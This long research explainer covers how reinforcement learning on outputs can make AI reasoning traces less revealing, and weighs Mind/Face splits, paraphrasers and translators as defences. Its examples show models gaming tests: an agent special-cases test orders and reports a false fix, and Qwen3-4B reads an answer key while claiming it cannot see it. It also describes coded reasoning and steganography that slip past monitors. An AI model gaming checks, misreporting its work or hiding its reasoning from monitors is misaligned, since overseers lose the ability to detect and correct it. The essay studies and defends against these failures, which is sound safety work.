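Taken literally, the rule would exclude DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language, because a program has to read the trace to count the words. Such a reward seems unlikely to teach a model to conceal cheating, so a developer might reasonably want an exception for it. But the rule as reported covers only automated graders, so it does not stop traces from influencing the people who rate a model's answers.

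### The cost of blind graders

A grader that cannot read the trace will miss some cheating, as GPT-4o did in OpenAI's experiment when it read only actions and outputs. If other graders miss about as much, many dishonest attempts will get full marks, and training will make cheating more common. In its guidelines, OpenAI nevertheless asks developers to tune their graders to penalize models for exploiting the training environment, which the graders will have to detect from the models' behavior alone.

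Other measures in the guidelines could make up for part of the loss. OpenAI recommends that developers clean up their training tasks, using AI agents and manual review, so that there are fewer faults to exploit. It also recommends live monitoring with high recall, so that nearly all misaligned actions are caught, even if that causes some false alarms. A serious alert should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run.

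In the delivery agent's case, the attempt might pass the tests and receive full marks, while the monitor flags the agent's admission and alerts an engineer. The engineer looks at the task, sees that three orders are too few to test a delivery calculation, and adds fifty more with unusual weights and destinations. The next time the agent special-cases the original three orders, it fails. This removes the reward for cheating without ever penalizing the agent for admitting it.

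But the monitor's results can still affect which model a developer keeps. Suppose a developer abandons a training run because the monitor raised too many alarms, starts another with different settings, and keeps that model because it triggered fewer. The second model may cheat less, or it may just write less about its cheating, and the developer's choice favors both. A ban on graders does not remove this selection pressure, though it is much weaker than the pressure from a grader, because a developer makes only a few such choices while reinforcement learning adjusts the weights after every batch of attempts.

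The developer therefore needs a way to tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehavior. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Such a test can help if it includes tasks where experimenters have other evidence of whether the model cheated. If the monitor misses cheating on those tasks that it would have caught in an earlier version of the model, the developer has reason to distrust the monitor when it reports no cheating.

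## Can training the output alone still change the reasoning?

Training could still make a model's traces less revealing even if the developer followed OpenAI's 2026 guideline exactly and no automated grader ever read a trace. Graders would still score closing messages and edited files, and those scores would change the weights that produce the trace. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) reported that penalizing only the output made a small model talk less about its cheating in its trace. They called the effect feedback spillover and suggested two mechanisms for it.

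### How a penalty on the output reaches the trace

In a hypothetical earlier stage of its training, the delivery agent is sometimes honest about the fixed charges in its closing messages. Customers dislike these messages, so the developer adds a grader that reads only the closing message and takes off a point if it mentions the charges.

Call the customer's request x, the trace c and the output o. The agent writes the trace first and then writes the output with the trace in front of it, so the probability of the whole attempt is p(c|x) × p(o|x,c). REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, changes the logarithm of that probability in proportion to the reward, R. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the update to the weights has two terms:

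update = R × [∇ log p(c|x) + ∇ log p(o|x,c)]

The term ∇ log p(c|x) is the direction in which to shift the weights to make that trace more likely, and the other term does the same for the output. The grader computed R from the output alone, but R multiplies both terms. This is intended, because when an answer is right, multiplying by R also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, which is how the model learns to reason usefully.

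Suppose the agent writes one of two traces, each half the time. The candid one contains "I'll return the expected charge for each of those", and the bland one contains only "Let me look at the tests again". Both lead to the same special-cased function, which passes the tests and earns a reward of 1, but the agent loses that point if its closing message mentions the fixed charges. It mentions them 80% of the time after the candid trace and 20% of the time after the bland one, so the expected rewards are 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The average is 0.5, so training makes the candid trace less likely and the bland one more likely, even though no grader has read either.

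To see how quickly this could happen, suppose one adjustable number θ sets the share of candid traces at 1/(1 + e^−θ), and each update adds the expected gradient to θ. At the start, θ is 0 and the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.15. If the chances of a penalty stay the same, about 46% of traces are candid after one update, and fewer than 10% are after 22 updates.

In practice the two chances would not stay the same, because the output's own term gradually trains the agent to leave the fixed charges out of its message, whichever trace it has written. The pressure on the trace is proportional to the gap between the two chances (0.8 − 0.2 at the start), so it weakens as the gap closes. If the agent learns to omit the charges from its messages fast enough, its traces may keep much of their candour, but this reward would not restore any candour already lost.

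lukemarks and colleagues call this conditional feedback spillover, because the output is conditioned on the trace that precedes it. In the delivery example, it arises only because the grader detects the special-casing through the agent's own account of it. A grader that inspected the function would take off the point after either trace, and the two would score equally again. Traces that led to an honest repair would then gain on both, as the developer would want. OpenAI's guidelines ask for graders that penalize a model for exploiting its training environment, and the effect of such graders on the trace is likely to depend on whether they find the exploit in the model's actions or in its description of them.

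### Spillover through shared weights

Even if the penalty never multiplied the trace's term, the output's term would still change weights that the model also uses to write its trace. Korbak and colleagues suggested that when a model is trained to give answers that a preference model scores highly, some of the pressure could reach the trace if the same weights produce both, as they usually do in transformers. lukemarks and colleagues call this parametric feedback spillover and describe it as a kind of generalization, in which a model trained to make its outputs look safe comes to make everything it writes look safe. The delivery agent might learn to avoid the words "fixed charges" in its messages and so become less likely to write them anywhere, including in its trace.

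One of the researchers later regretted the names "parametric spillover" and "conditional spillover" because they suggest two different effects, when they are two explanations of the same effect. If an admission disappears from the traces, an experimenter can't tell from reading them which mechanism removed it, but can find out by disabling one mechanism and seeing how much of the effect remains. Using separate weights for the trace and the output rules out parametric spillover. In the note's runs, using two models only partly prevented the effect, so the same researcher thought that conditional spillover was probably occurring too.

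### Leaving the penalty out of the trace's update

The researcher also proposed a way to disable conditional spillover, in the discussion under a second copy of the note, *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*. Write the reward as a sum of two parts, one for completing the task and one (zero or negative) for the penalty. The ordinary update is then:

(task reward + penalty) × (trace term + output term)

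The proposed update drops one of the four products, the penalty times the trace term:

task reward × trace term + (task reward + penalty) × output term

In the delivery example, the trace's term now receives 1 whether the trace is candid or bland. The difference of 0.6 disappears, so training no longer favors either trace. The output's term still includes the penalty, so the agent still learns to leave the fixed charges out of its closing message. The change protects the monitor, which reads the trace, but doesn't help a customer who relies on the message.

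Similar techniques already exist. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper about shortening traces, splits the trace where the right answer first appears, so that training can treat what follows as inefficient. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) lists several other methods that vary the advantage from token to token. Researchers developed these methods to make training more effective, but a developer could use a similar technique to confine a penalty to the output.

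However, the developer must be able to separate the penalty from the rest of the reward. If a reward model gives one score for how much people will like a reply, that score combines correctness, tone and frankness, so there is no separate penalty to leave out of the trace's term. The developer may also want the penalty to improve the reasoning. A penalty for dangerous instructions in an answer might usefully teach a model to think harder about whether to refuse, but it could teach this only indirectly if it were left out of the trace's term. Parametric spillover would also remain unless the developer used separate weights.

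### A small model with an answer key

The experiments in the note used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with about four billion parameters. lukemarks and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE on text puzzles. They gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted a penalty that depended on the output. In some runs, the penalty was a fixed amount for each use of a banned word, up to a maximum.

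In one puzzle, the model read descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learned which of them activated a detector. It then had to predict whether a new object would activate it and briefly explain the answer. The researchers penalized the word "detector" in the answer and explanation. Across many runs, the word also became rarer in the reasoning traces, and it disappeared from them in one run that the researchers acknowledge choosing as an illustration. The model had nothing to conceal in this task, so the result shows that a habit of wording can spread from the output to the trace, but not that misbehaviour becomes harder to detect.

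Another task did give the model something to conceal. The model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones and submit its answer to a small program, which compared it with a stored value named `GROUND_TRUTH`. The researchers had added a random nonzero number to the stored value, so the right answer always failed. To pass, the model had to open the program and copy the stored value, or rewrite the program to accept any answer.

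When the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost disappeared from the traces, and the model passed as often as before. They count this as obfuscation because the model was still reading the value it no longer called by that name. The change would defeat a monitor that searched for the phrase. But the model usually called the value "the answer" instead, and in one sample it wrote in its trace that the verifier expects 22. A monitor that understood that sentence would still have had a good clue to where the number came from.

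In a third, more telling set of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini graded whether the model being trained was talking about reading the verifier's code. The researchers showed the grader only the user's messages and the model's short explanations of its commands, not the commands or the trace. They told it to give full marks if it was unsure, so sufficiently vague explanations escaped the penalty.

Early in these runs, the model openly mentioned in its traces that the code was available and that it gave the answer as, for example, 7. Later, the model went back to the grid and attempted the problem again without mentioning the code. Its explanations became false as well as vague. In most attempts, it read the verifier's code and claimed in the same turn that it couldn't see it. The researchers saw no such denials in runs without the penalty.

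Because an honest answer could not pass, the pass rate roughly measures successful cheating. In runs of 10,000 attempts, it was 93.8% without the penalty and 82.6% with it. The researchers also had the judge score the traces, purely as a measurement, and the penalty those traces would have earned fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13. Successful cheating fell by about 12%, while signs of cheating in the traces fell by about 60%. In a single run of 40,000 attempts, which lukemarks described in the comments, the traces' score fell further, to 0.05, but the pass rate was 87%.

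### How far the result carries

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, praised the work in the comments but listed many caveats. The cheat was easy and needed little or no reasoning. With only one task, the model could learn tricks specific to it. The researchers had also designed the reward to cause obfuscation, even hiding the command from the judge, and had sabotaged the task so that only cheating was rewarded. Shah did not find the results very alarming. He thought the lower pass rate might mean that rewards that cause obfuscation make the model less successful, or that the penalty had reduced the bad behaviour as intended.

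The longer run is some evidence against both readings, because the traces became less revealing while the pass rate partly recovered. But it is only one run, and lukemarks was reluctant to infer much from the figures. The sabotage seems the more serious limitation, because it left Qwen3-4B no honest way to succeed. In OpenAI's experiment with a penalty on the trace itself, the agent could respond by solving more tasks honestly, and to some extent it did. The note cannot show how much of the penalty's effect would have been better behaviour if Qwen3-4B had also had that option.

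Shah also asked how hard the researchers had to try. According to lukemarks, they did not have to try very hard. The two banned terms were the first they tested, although they went through several prompts for the judge before its penalty behaved sensibly. Another reader spent two hours checking the judge's code for bugs and found none. So the effect is probably real in this setting. But Schulz goes too far in citing the work as evidence that models might learn obfuscation under realistic circumstances, because the researchers call their own environments toys.

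Tomek Korbak, first author of the paper on monitorability, had a different doubt about the banned words. A model can satisfy a penalty on one word by changing the few weights in its last layer that control that word, which makes the word less likely everywhere. This would be a shallow form of parametric spillover, and it would not help a model hide anything more complicated. The researchers agreed and said this was why they had tried the judge.

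Both the word penalties and the judge taught the model to omit something it did not need to write. Several commenters distinguished this from coded reasoning, in which a model still works through a problem in its trace but in a form that a monitor can't read. A model that has to reason in writing to cheat can't leave that reasoning out, so it would need a code to hide it, and the note contains no sign of one. *Large Language Models Can Learn and Generalize Steganographic Chain-of-Thought Under Process Supervision* reports that models can learn coded reasoning when the penalty applies to the trace itself. One commenter described related runs in which a model penalized for using certain names replaced them with nicknames or filler words, and did the same with names it had not seen in training. The same commenter expected that if the penalty applied only to a recap written after the reasoning,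 the model would drop the names from the recap because it would no longer need them.

A harder version of the detector puzzle could test this. One reader suggested three detectors, for warm colours, soft objects and round objects, and a fourth that responds when the first is active together with either of the others. If the model had to write out these steps to get the answer, a penalty on the output might leave them in the trace, because omitting them would cost the model its point for the task. If it produced a code instead, that would be much worse news for monitoring. (Even this puzzle might be too easy, as the reader saw, since a small model may be able to solve it without writing anything down.)

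### Would larger models show less spillover?

A commenter whom Korbak calls Sam expected less spillover in models that distinguish more sharply between trace and output. If a model treats both as parts of one response, training either should also affect the other, and Sam suspected that Qwen3-4B does this because it is so small. Korbak also expected less spillover in larger models and in models with more reasoning training. Sam suggested repeating the experiment with models of several sizes, and also telling the model in advance that it might lose points for an admission in its output but not in its trace.

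The algebra partly supports this expectation. A model that could write a candid trace and then a discreet message would have nearly the same chance of a penalty whether or not its trace was candid. If that chance were 50% in both cases, the expected rewards would be equal and conditional spillover would stop. Parametric spillover should also be weaker if the model has learned to write traces and outputs differently. Korbak suggested forcing a separation by giving the trace and the output different vocabularies.

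OpenAI has measured a related property called controllability, which is how well a model can change features of its trace to make it harder to monitor. Current reasoning models do this poorly even when they have information that someone is monitoring them. If a model that treats its trace as ordinary answer text can control it more easily, then controllability is a rough guide to how sharply the model separates its trace from its answer. On that assumption, OpenAI's results support only half of the prediction. Controllability falls with further training, as Korbak's expectation would suggest, but it is higher in larger models. The comparison is also limited because controllability measures what a model can do on request, while spillover requires neither a request nor intention.

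More direct evidence from larger models appeared in October 2026. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained the two gpt-oss models and a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron with about 30 billion parameters. As in the note, the reward depended on the output alone, but it rewarded the wrong thing, as a faulty test suite does, instead of penalizing admissions. Training applied the same advantage to the tokens of the trace and the output.

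Yan and Hewitt set three tasks. In one, the prompt gave a word limit and the reward went only to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model divided a score between two responses that people had liked equally, and earned the most by favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. In the third, it wrote programs and earned a point for passing some but not all of the tests. For comparison, they also trained copies of each model on the correct rewards. The copies trained on the wrong rewards did what those rewards favoured in 87% of attempts, compared with 5% for the copies trained on the correct ones. GPT-5.6 Luna, a monitor that read the instructions and the trace, flagged only 18% of these attempts.

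In the task with the word limit, the traces kept discussing how to stay within it, while the answers could be three times too long. The output had changed but the trace had not, so this is not quite the same failure as in the note. In some of the programming runs, the traces did change, shrinking to phrases such as "Output code". That is closer to spillover, although the researchers did not establish the cause. When the traces remained long and contained a draft of the program, the monitor could often detect that the draft was wrong.

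The rewards were artificial, because few developers would train a model to disobey its instructions outright. Yan and Hewitt partly address this objection by repeating the first task without the word limit in the prompt. The models then had no instruction to contradict, but monitoring remained poor except for gpt-oss-120b, whose traces listed so many topics that a long answer was easy to predict.

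These results cast some doubt on whether a sharper distinction between trace and output will protect monitoring. It should reduce spillover, but a model can also learn a bad habit in its output that never appears in its trace, and a monitor would miss that too. Leaving a penalty out of the trace's update would not have helped here, because the reward was a single number with no penalty in it. The 2026 work also leaves open what output penalties do to large models. Hadida and colleagues, whom Yan and Hewitt cite, report that obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalize to unseen tasks. In 2025, Schulz called it an open problem to compare the pressure in tests that train a model to evade a monitor with the pressure in real training. The same difficulty applies to experiments on spillover.

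Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to train the model to write about what it is rewarded for. After a first training run, another model compares high-scoring and low-scoring outputs and describes what the reward seems to favour. The researchers then train a fresh copy of the original model, adding this description to the prompt for half of its attempts. They update the model as though the description had not been there, so that it learns to mention the reward unprompted. The monitor then caught 85% of the attempts that exploited the wrong reward, and some traces contained blunt remarks such as "We need to produce buggy solution". The monitor also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models, most of all in the task of scoring two responses. There, a trace could look suspicious even when it repeated an accurate description of the proper reward.

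## How would a model be split into a reasoner and a writer?

A single network writes both the delivery agent's trace and its closing message, so training it to write reassuring messages also changes the weights that produce the trace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, has proposed using a separate network for each. He calls the one that writes the message the Face. He first called the one that writes the trace the Shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories that had become an online joke about what lies behind a chatbot's friendly manner, and now calls it the Mind.

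The fullest version of the proposal puts a third network, a paraphraser, between the two. Schulz, who calls the Face a "mask", describes the procedure:

1. The Mind reads the user's request and writes a trace.
2. The paraphraser writes several versions of the trace that differ in wording but mean the same.
3. The Face reads the request and one of these versions, and writes the output.

A grader then scores the output, and training uses the score to update both the Mind and the Face. The paraphraser is an ordinary language model whose weights stay frozen. In a version Kokotajlo sketched in July 2025, the Mind is a company's flagship model, which reasons at length and reaches a conclusion. The company trains the Face to turn that reasoning and conclusion into a reply that people will rate highly. He also suggested a third model that would summarize the Mind's reasoning accurately for users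 while leaving out dangerous or private information.

In the delivery example, the Mind writes that the real bug is hard to find and that it will return the expected charge for each of the three orders in the tests. The paraphraser turns this into "I can't easily locate the fault. Since the tests cover three orders, the function can just return the right charge for each." The Face edits the function, runs the tests and tells the customer that it has fixed a rounding error. If the tests failed, the result would go back to the Mind for more reasoning. The customer still gets a false message, but the developer hopes that a monitor reading the Mind's trace will keep finding the admission.

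The paraphraser discourages the Mind from developing a private language. Suppose the Mind has started using "fixture lookup, as before" to mean special-casing the tests. The paraphraser, which hasn't learned this meaning, might write "Check the saved files again." The Face would then look in the wrong place, the tests would fail and the attempt would score nothing. Training therefore favours traces that an ordinary language model can understand. Schulz adds that rewording might also scramble a message hidden in details such as the choice between synonyms, unless the paraphraser mistakes those details for part of the meaning.

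### Separate weights and separate rewards

With two models, the update splits into two updates, one for each set of weights. If both models receive the whole reward, they are:

Mind's update = (task reward + penalty) × ∇ log p_M(c|x)

Face's update = (task reward + penalty) × ∇ log p_F(o|x,c)

Here p_M is the probability that the Mind assigns to its trace c after reading the request x, and p_F is the probability that the Face assigns to the output o after reading x and c. This leaves out the paraphraser. Updating the Face doesn't change the Mind's weights, so if the Face learns to be discreet, that habit can't spread to the Mind through shared parameters.

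But the penalty for what the Face writes still multiplies the Mind's update. If the Face mentions the fixed charges as often as the single agent did in the earlier calculation, the Mind's candid traces again receive an average reward of 0.2 and its bland ones 0.8, so training makes the Mind less candid too. The paraphraser doesn't prevent this, because it is meant to pass the Mind's meaning to the Face, and the admission is part of that meaning.

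The developer also has to leave the penalty out of the Mind's reward:

Mind's update = task reward × ∇ log p_M(c|x)

A researcher who worked on the 2025 note on feedback spillover had proposed leaving the penalty out of the trace's update, and also suggested combining that change with two models. Training would then not reward the Mind for writing traces that help the Face conceal something. The table uses the same numbers to compare the possible arrangements.

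| Arrangement | Average reward for a candid trace | Average reward for a bland trace | Does the output's update change the weights that write the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, whole reward for trace and output | 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| One model, penalty left out of the trace's update | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Mind and Face, whole reward for both | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |
| Mind and Face, task reward only for the Mind | 1 | 1 | No |

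Even in the last arrangement, the Face's penalties can still affect the Mind, because the Mind's task reward depends on what the Face does. Suppose the penalties make the Face tend to avoid anything that looks like special-casing. After a trace that openly describes the trick, it edits the function as planned in only nine attempts out of ten, but after a trace that just lists three charges to return, it always does. Candid traces then earn 0.9 on average and the others earn 1, so training still puts some pressure against candour, though much less than before. The developer could reduce this pressure further by applying the penalties only to updates for the Face's messages, not to updates for its edits.

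As with a single model, the developer must be able to separate the penalty from the task reward. On coding tasks, the developer can do this by giving the test runner's score to both models and a preference model's score only to the Face. For advice or essays, the developer might have to either train the Mind on people's ratings or not train it on such work.

### The experiment with two models

lukemarks and colleagues tried a simplified split, without a paraphraser, on their detector puzzle. They trained two models side by side, one to write the trace and the other to write the output, and again penalized the word "detector" in the output only. The word sometimes survived in the traces, but the results varied a great deal from run to run. The researchers called this "some positive evidence" for the technique.

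That seems about right, since the penalty could still reach the Mind through its reward. This pressure lasts only until the Face learns to avoid the word whatever the trace contains. The runs may therefore have varied because some Faces learned this sooner, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

The experiment did not test the main hope for the design. The model had nothing to hide in the puzzle, so the word's survival doesn't show that a Mind would keep admitting to special-casing. The runs also didn't include the change to the Mind's reward, which the researcher proposed later, when discussing the results. The argument so far suggests that this change matters as much as the second set of weights.

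### What a split costs, and whether anyone uses one

Kokotajlo used to think companies would be reluctant to adopt the design because of its expense, although he had not calculated the cost. When he asked about it in the discussion of the note, the researchers gave two reasons why a split takes more compute than a single model. The provider must keep two sets of weights in memory, and the Face must process the whole request and trace before it can write its first word. A single model doesn't have to reprocess the request and trace because it saves intermediate results, known as keys and values, for each token it reads or writes and looks them up later. The Face can't use the Mind's saved results because they depend on the Mind's weights.

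The researchers also gave an upper limit on the compute needed. A provider could keep both models up to date by running both at every token, using the Mind's token during reasoning and the Face's token during output. With two models of equal size, this takes at most twice the compute of ordinary generation, and the researchers expected the actual amount to be lower. Their two-model training runs, which they had not tried to optimize, took about 30% longer for the same number of attempts. These runs used the task with the answer key, and another model judged the outputs.

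The Face has an easier job than the Mind, so it could be smaller, which would save more compute. The compute needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so if the Face were a tenth of the Mind's size, even the naive method would add only about 10% to the compute.

A small Face might not be able to do the delivery agent's job, because it would have to edit the function correctly. The Mind could write the new code in its conclusion and leave only the closing message to the Face, but then the same weights would write both the trace and the code. If the code were graded on anything more than passing the tests, such as how tidy it looked to a reviewer, training on that grade could change the Mind's trace in the ways the split was meant to prevent. Using a smaller Face therefore weakens the split's protection, because the Mind has to write more of the output.

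The upper limit also leaves out the paraphraser, which has to rewrite the whole trace at least once, and several times in the version Schulz describes. A reasoning trace can be several times as long as the answer, so paraphrasing it may cost more than running the Face. The customer would also wait longer, because the paraphraser can't reword the end of the trace until the Mind has written it.

No developer appears to have adopted a full Mind/Face split. The closest thing in commercial use is the summarizer, which Kokotajlo found encouraging because he thought companies already passing raw traces to a second model "might just go all the way". He had also been hopeful in March 2025, when Baker and colleagues suggested that developers might supervise only part of a trace. He thought this sounded like a reference to his design or something close to it, but OpenAI has not announced that it uses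 such a design.

### Does rewording the trace stop hidden reasoning?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, argued that paraphrasers would become almost useless as models grew more capable. He treated a trace as a message from a model to its later self. A model might attach different meanings to wordings that people treat as equivalent, and a paraphraser removes these extra meanings by swapping one wording for another. Ruthenis objected that this limits all of the model's thinking equally, not just the thinking that worries the developer, so the model would learn to write longer traces and scheme as much as before.

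He also pointed out that a hidden goal doesn't have to be passed along as a message in the trace. A model that has absorbed the goal will have it on every input, however thoroughly the trace is scrambled. If the sentence "I need to design unit tests for this module" leads the model to think about sabotaging the tests, then "several unit tests are needed here" may do the same. Rewording would then preserve the sabotage for the same reason it preserves the useful work.

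Kokotajlo replied by distinguishing two kinds of misbehaviour. In the first, a model might hold back on alignment research by following sensible but fruitless lines of thought. He agreed that a paraphraser doesn't prevent this, since every step means what it appears to mean. The second kind requires a lot of reasoning. His example was a model trying to put a subtle security flaw into a program. Writing good code would take it 100 steps of reasoning, while inventing the flaw would take 300, and the model would have to make those 300 steps look like an honest but unlucky attempt to write good code.

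Without a paraphraser, the model could hide a coded message in its choice of wording. Each step might have 10 or even 100 equivalent wordings, and a choice among 100 can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. Three hundred such steps could carry nearly 2,000 bits, enough for about 250 characters of ordinary computer text. If a paraphraser chooses the wording without regard to the original, the message is lost. The model can still attach hidden meanings to the ideas themselves, but each idea must then follow plausibly from the one before it in both the innocent argument and the hidden one. The model could match the two arguments step by step if it already had both, but it starts with neither, and its task is to find them. Ruthenis came to accept that a paraphraser would force the scheming into a single forward pass, or one trip through the network's layers.

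This is a substantial concession, but it applies only if the paraphraser rewords each step before the Mind reads it again. In the three-part design, the paraphraser gets the trace only after the Mind has finished it, so the Mind reads its own original wording throughout. It could work through all 300 steps in coded language and pass on an innocent-looking plan that contained the flaw. Schulz allows for rewording the trace both during the reasoning and before the answer, but Kokotajlo's reply depends on rewording during the reasoning. That would be slower, and riskier for a coding agent, which depends on exact names and numbers. If a paraphraser turned `delivery_charge` into "the shipping fee", the agent might edit a function that doesn't exist.

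### A shared code between the two models

The Mind and the Face could also develop a code together. Schulz thinks this is harder than a single model developing a code for itself, because both models must learn the code before it is useful. They would naturally settle on human language, since both know it at the start. Joint training could still lead them away from it, because it rewards any signal that raises their shared score. For example, the delivery agent's Mind might start writing that it has checked the tests twice whenever the Face should keep quiet about the fixed charges. A faithful paraphraser would preserve this signal, because it is part of the trace's apparent meaning.

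Experiments give some support to the worry. Schulz cites 2024 work by Mathew and colleagues in which two models were explicitly trained to get hidden messages past a paraphraser and, with enough training, succeeded. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models learn to hide a known message in other text more readily than they learn to reason in hidden form. This makes the boundary between Mind and Face especially vulnerable, because a Mind that has already decided what to do only needs to send a message. However, the models in the 2024 experiment were rewarded for hiding messages, and a Mind that receives only the task reward has much less reason to send the Face secret advice about its messages.

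Schulz suggests two precautions. A developer could train the system without a paraphraser and add one only when customers use it. If performance held up, that would be some evidence that the wording had not been carrying important hidden information. If training without a paraphraser produced a code, the developer could instead train with one paraphraser and deploy a very different one, hoping that a code suited to the first would fail with the second. Neither precaution would catch the signal about checking the tests twice, because any competent paraphraser would preserve it.

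Freezing one of the models is a more thorough remedy, since a frozen model can't learn a new code and the other model has to address it in ordinary language. But a frozen model can't improve, which Schulz counts as a loss to the system's capabilities. Freezing the Face would also defeat much of its purpose, because the developer wanted a part it could safely train to please people. The paraphraser is a better choice because it only needs to reword text.

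One reader of the 2025 note did suggest a frozen Face, meaning a weaker model that isn't trained while a stronger model, the Mind, learns to help it earn the reward. The Mind would have no reason to flatter the Face, and the Face might refuse to carry out a cheat that it understood. Those refusals could easily become a problem, though. If the Face refuses whenever the Mind proposes to special-case the tests, the Mind earns more reward by describing the special-casing in terms that the Face doesn't recognize, and a monitor may not recognize them either.

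### A Face that deceives people

Some people may dislike the design because it trains one part of the system, the Face, on what people like to hear. The Face could well learn to lie, and if the Mind shares its reward, the Mind may learn to help. The Mind might write "Tell the customer it was a rounding error," in which case a monitor could read the plan to deceive. It might instead leave out its admission so that the Face has less to let slip, which is worse because the monitor then has nothing to find. Training the Mind only on the task reward would not reward either kind of help.

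That still leaves the customer with a false message. A monitor could compare the message with the Mind's trace and report any conflict, which is easier than judging the message alone. The developer could also use the comparison as a grader for the Face, taking off a point when the Face claims a repair that the Mind never made. This would be dangerous in a single model, which could regain the point by changing its trace to match the lie. If the model is split and the Mind never receives the penalty, the Face has to change its message instead. This may be the best argument for a split over the simpler fix of leaving penalties out of the trace's update. That fix keeps one set of weights, so lessons about the message can still spread to the trace. But training the Face on the comparison would require a grader that reads traces, which OpenAI's 2026 guideline rules out.

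### Handing over to a frozen model

Schulz compares the Mind/Face split with several other ways of using more than one model. One, which he calls incremental steering, comes from Caleb Biddulph. An "optimized planner", which learns from the reward, begins the reasoning trace, and at a random point a "frozen planner" takes over and finishes the task. Training updates the optimized planner only on the last step it wrote before the handover.

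If the optimized planner's last step was "fixture lookup, as before", the frozen planner could not use it, and the attempt would probably fail. If the step was "return the expected charge for each of the three orders", the frozen planner could carry on from there and pass the tests. The reward therefore favours a plain description, even of a cheat. The frozen planner is never trained, so it can't learn to read codes as the Face in a three-part split might learn to read the Mind's. The three-part split has only the paraphraser to enforce plain language.

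Nobody had implemented this when Schulz wrote in October 2025. He thought it might impair learning, which seems likely when each attempt teaches the model about only one step, and might prevent the model from learning to reason more concisely. A commenter who liked the idea pointed out that it makes cheating easier to detect but no less rewarding, unless the frozen planner reliably rejects bad plans. Otherwise, the optimized planner learns to steer the frozen planner towards bad plans, and will follow such plans even more readily when it works alone.

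In Schulz's own proposal, trusted KV caching, a frozen copy of the model, taken before reinforcement learning, processes every token as the trained model writes. Whenever the trained model looks back at earlier text, it uses the keys and values saved by the frozen copy instead of its own. If the trained model has given "fixture lookup" a private meaning, those keys and values won't contain it, because the frozen copy never learned it. The two copies are identical when training begins, so the arrangement doesn't reduce the model's ability at the start. Running the frozen copy takes extra compute but need not slow the system down, since both copies can run at once. Schulz acknowledges that the method could fail, because the trained model might still work out a coded meaning afresh from the words themselves.

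### Translating a trace that nobody can read

All of these designs try to keep the trace readable. Schulz also considers letting the reasoning model think in whatever form works best, even one that people can't read, and training a separate translator to turn its reasoning into ordinary text for monitors. The reasoning model can finish a task without the translator, whereas a Mind can do nothing without its Face. A provider could therefore run the translator only in high-risk cases. Users would never see the translator's text, so it wouldn't need to be presentable.

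The difficulty is to train the translator when nobody knows the right translation. Schulz would use an earlier copy of the reasoning model, saved before reinforcement learning could have taught it any code. The translator reads the request x, the original trace and the answer a, and writes a translation t. Its reward depends on how likely the earlier copy, B, would have been to write that translation followed by that answer. In logarithms, this is a sum:

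log p_B(t, a | x) = log p_B(t | x) + log p_B(a | x, t)

The first term is higher when the translation is written the way the earlier copy would reason, without needless additions. The second is higher when the translation makes the answer likely. Suppose the delivery agent's output is a function with three fixed charges. Given a translation about a rounding error, the earlier copy would predict quite different code, so the second term would be low. It would be higher for a translation that mentions the three orders.

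The reward still measures only how plausible the translation is. If the agent had special-cased the tests because of a comment in the test file, a translation that attributed this to the difficulty of the bug might score just as well. Schulz accepts that the score may not capture the real reasoning. He also worries that a translator copied from the reasoning model to help it understand the code might share that model's tendency to hide things. Starting from the earlier copy avoids this, but the translator would then begin with less ability to understand the code. He would first test the method on a model deliberately taught a simple code, such as replacing some words with others, to see whether the translator could recover the original words.

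Schulz says one advantage of the translator is that it avoids spillover through shared weights. That holds for the translator's own wording, but the reasoning model still writes both its trace and its answer, so a penalty on the answer can change the trace before the translator sees it. If the delivery agent has stopped reasoning about the fixed charges in any form, the translator has no admission to recover. Only the Mind/Face split uses a separate model to write the output.

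Schulz has proposed a benchmark that could test many of these designs. The model trains on coding tasks with tests it can see, while the researchers hold back further tests of the same kind. If the model special-cases the visible tests, the gap between its two scores grows, whatever the trace contains. The delivery agent would fail the held-back tests at once, because they would include orders other than its three. For each design, the researchers would measure how quickly honest performance improves and how long training can continue before the model cheats without the monitor noticing. In Schulz's plan, a penalty on the trace creates the pressure to hide. To test a Mind/Face split, the researchers would also need runs in which the penalty falls on the closing message, some with the penalty included in the Mind's reward and some without it.

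## Have developers kept graders away from the reasoning?

Every design described so far depends on the developer knowing what its graders read. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several cases in which rewards had put pressure on reasoning traces, or could have, usually by accident.

| Model | Disclosure | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | October 2025 | Some pressure on traces; no figure |
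| Claude Opus 4.6 (small error) | February 2026 | Under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 8% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (same error as Mythos Preview) | April 2026 | No separate figure |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, among others | May 2026 | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking |

The percentages count every attempt in which the scoring software could read the trace, whether or not the trace changed the score. If the program that runs the delivery tests received the agent's whole transcript by mistake, it would still run only the edited files, and the agent's admission would not affect the score. A preference model that received the same transcript might well take off a point for the admission.

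### METR's questions about Claude Opus 4

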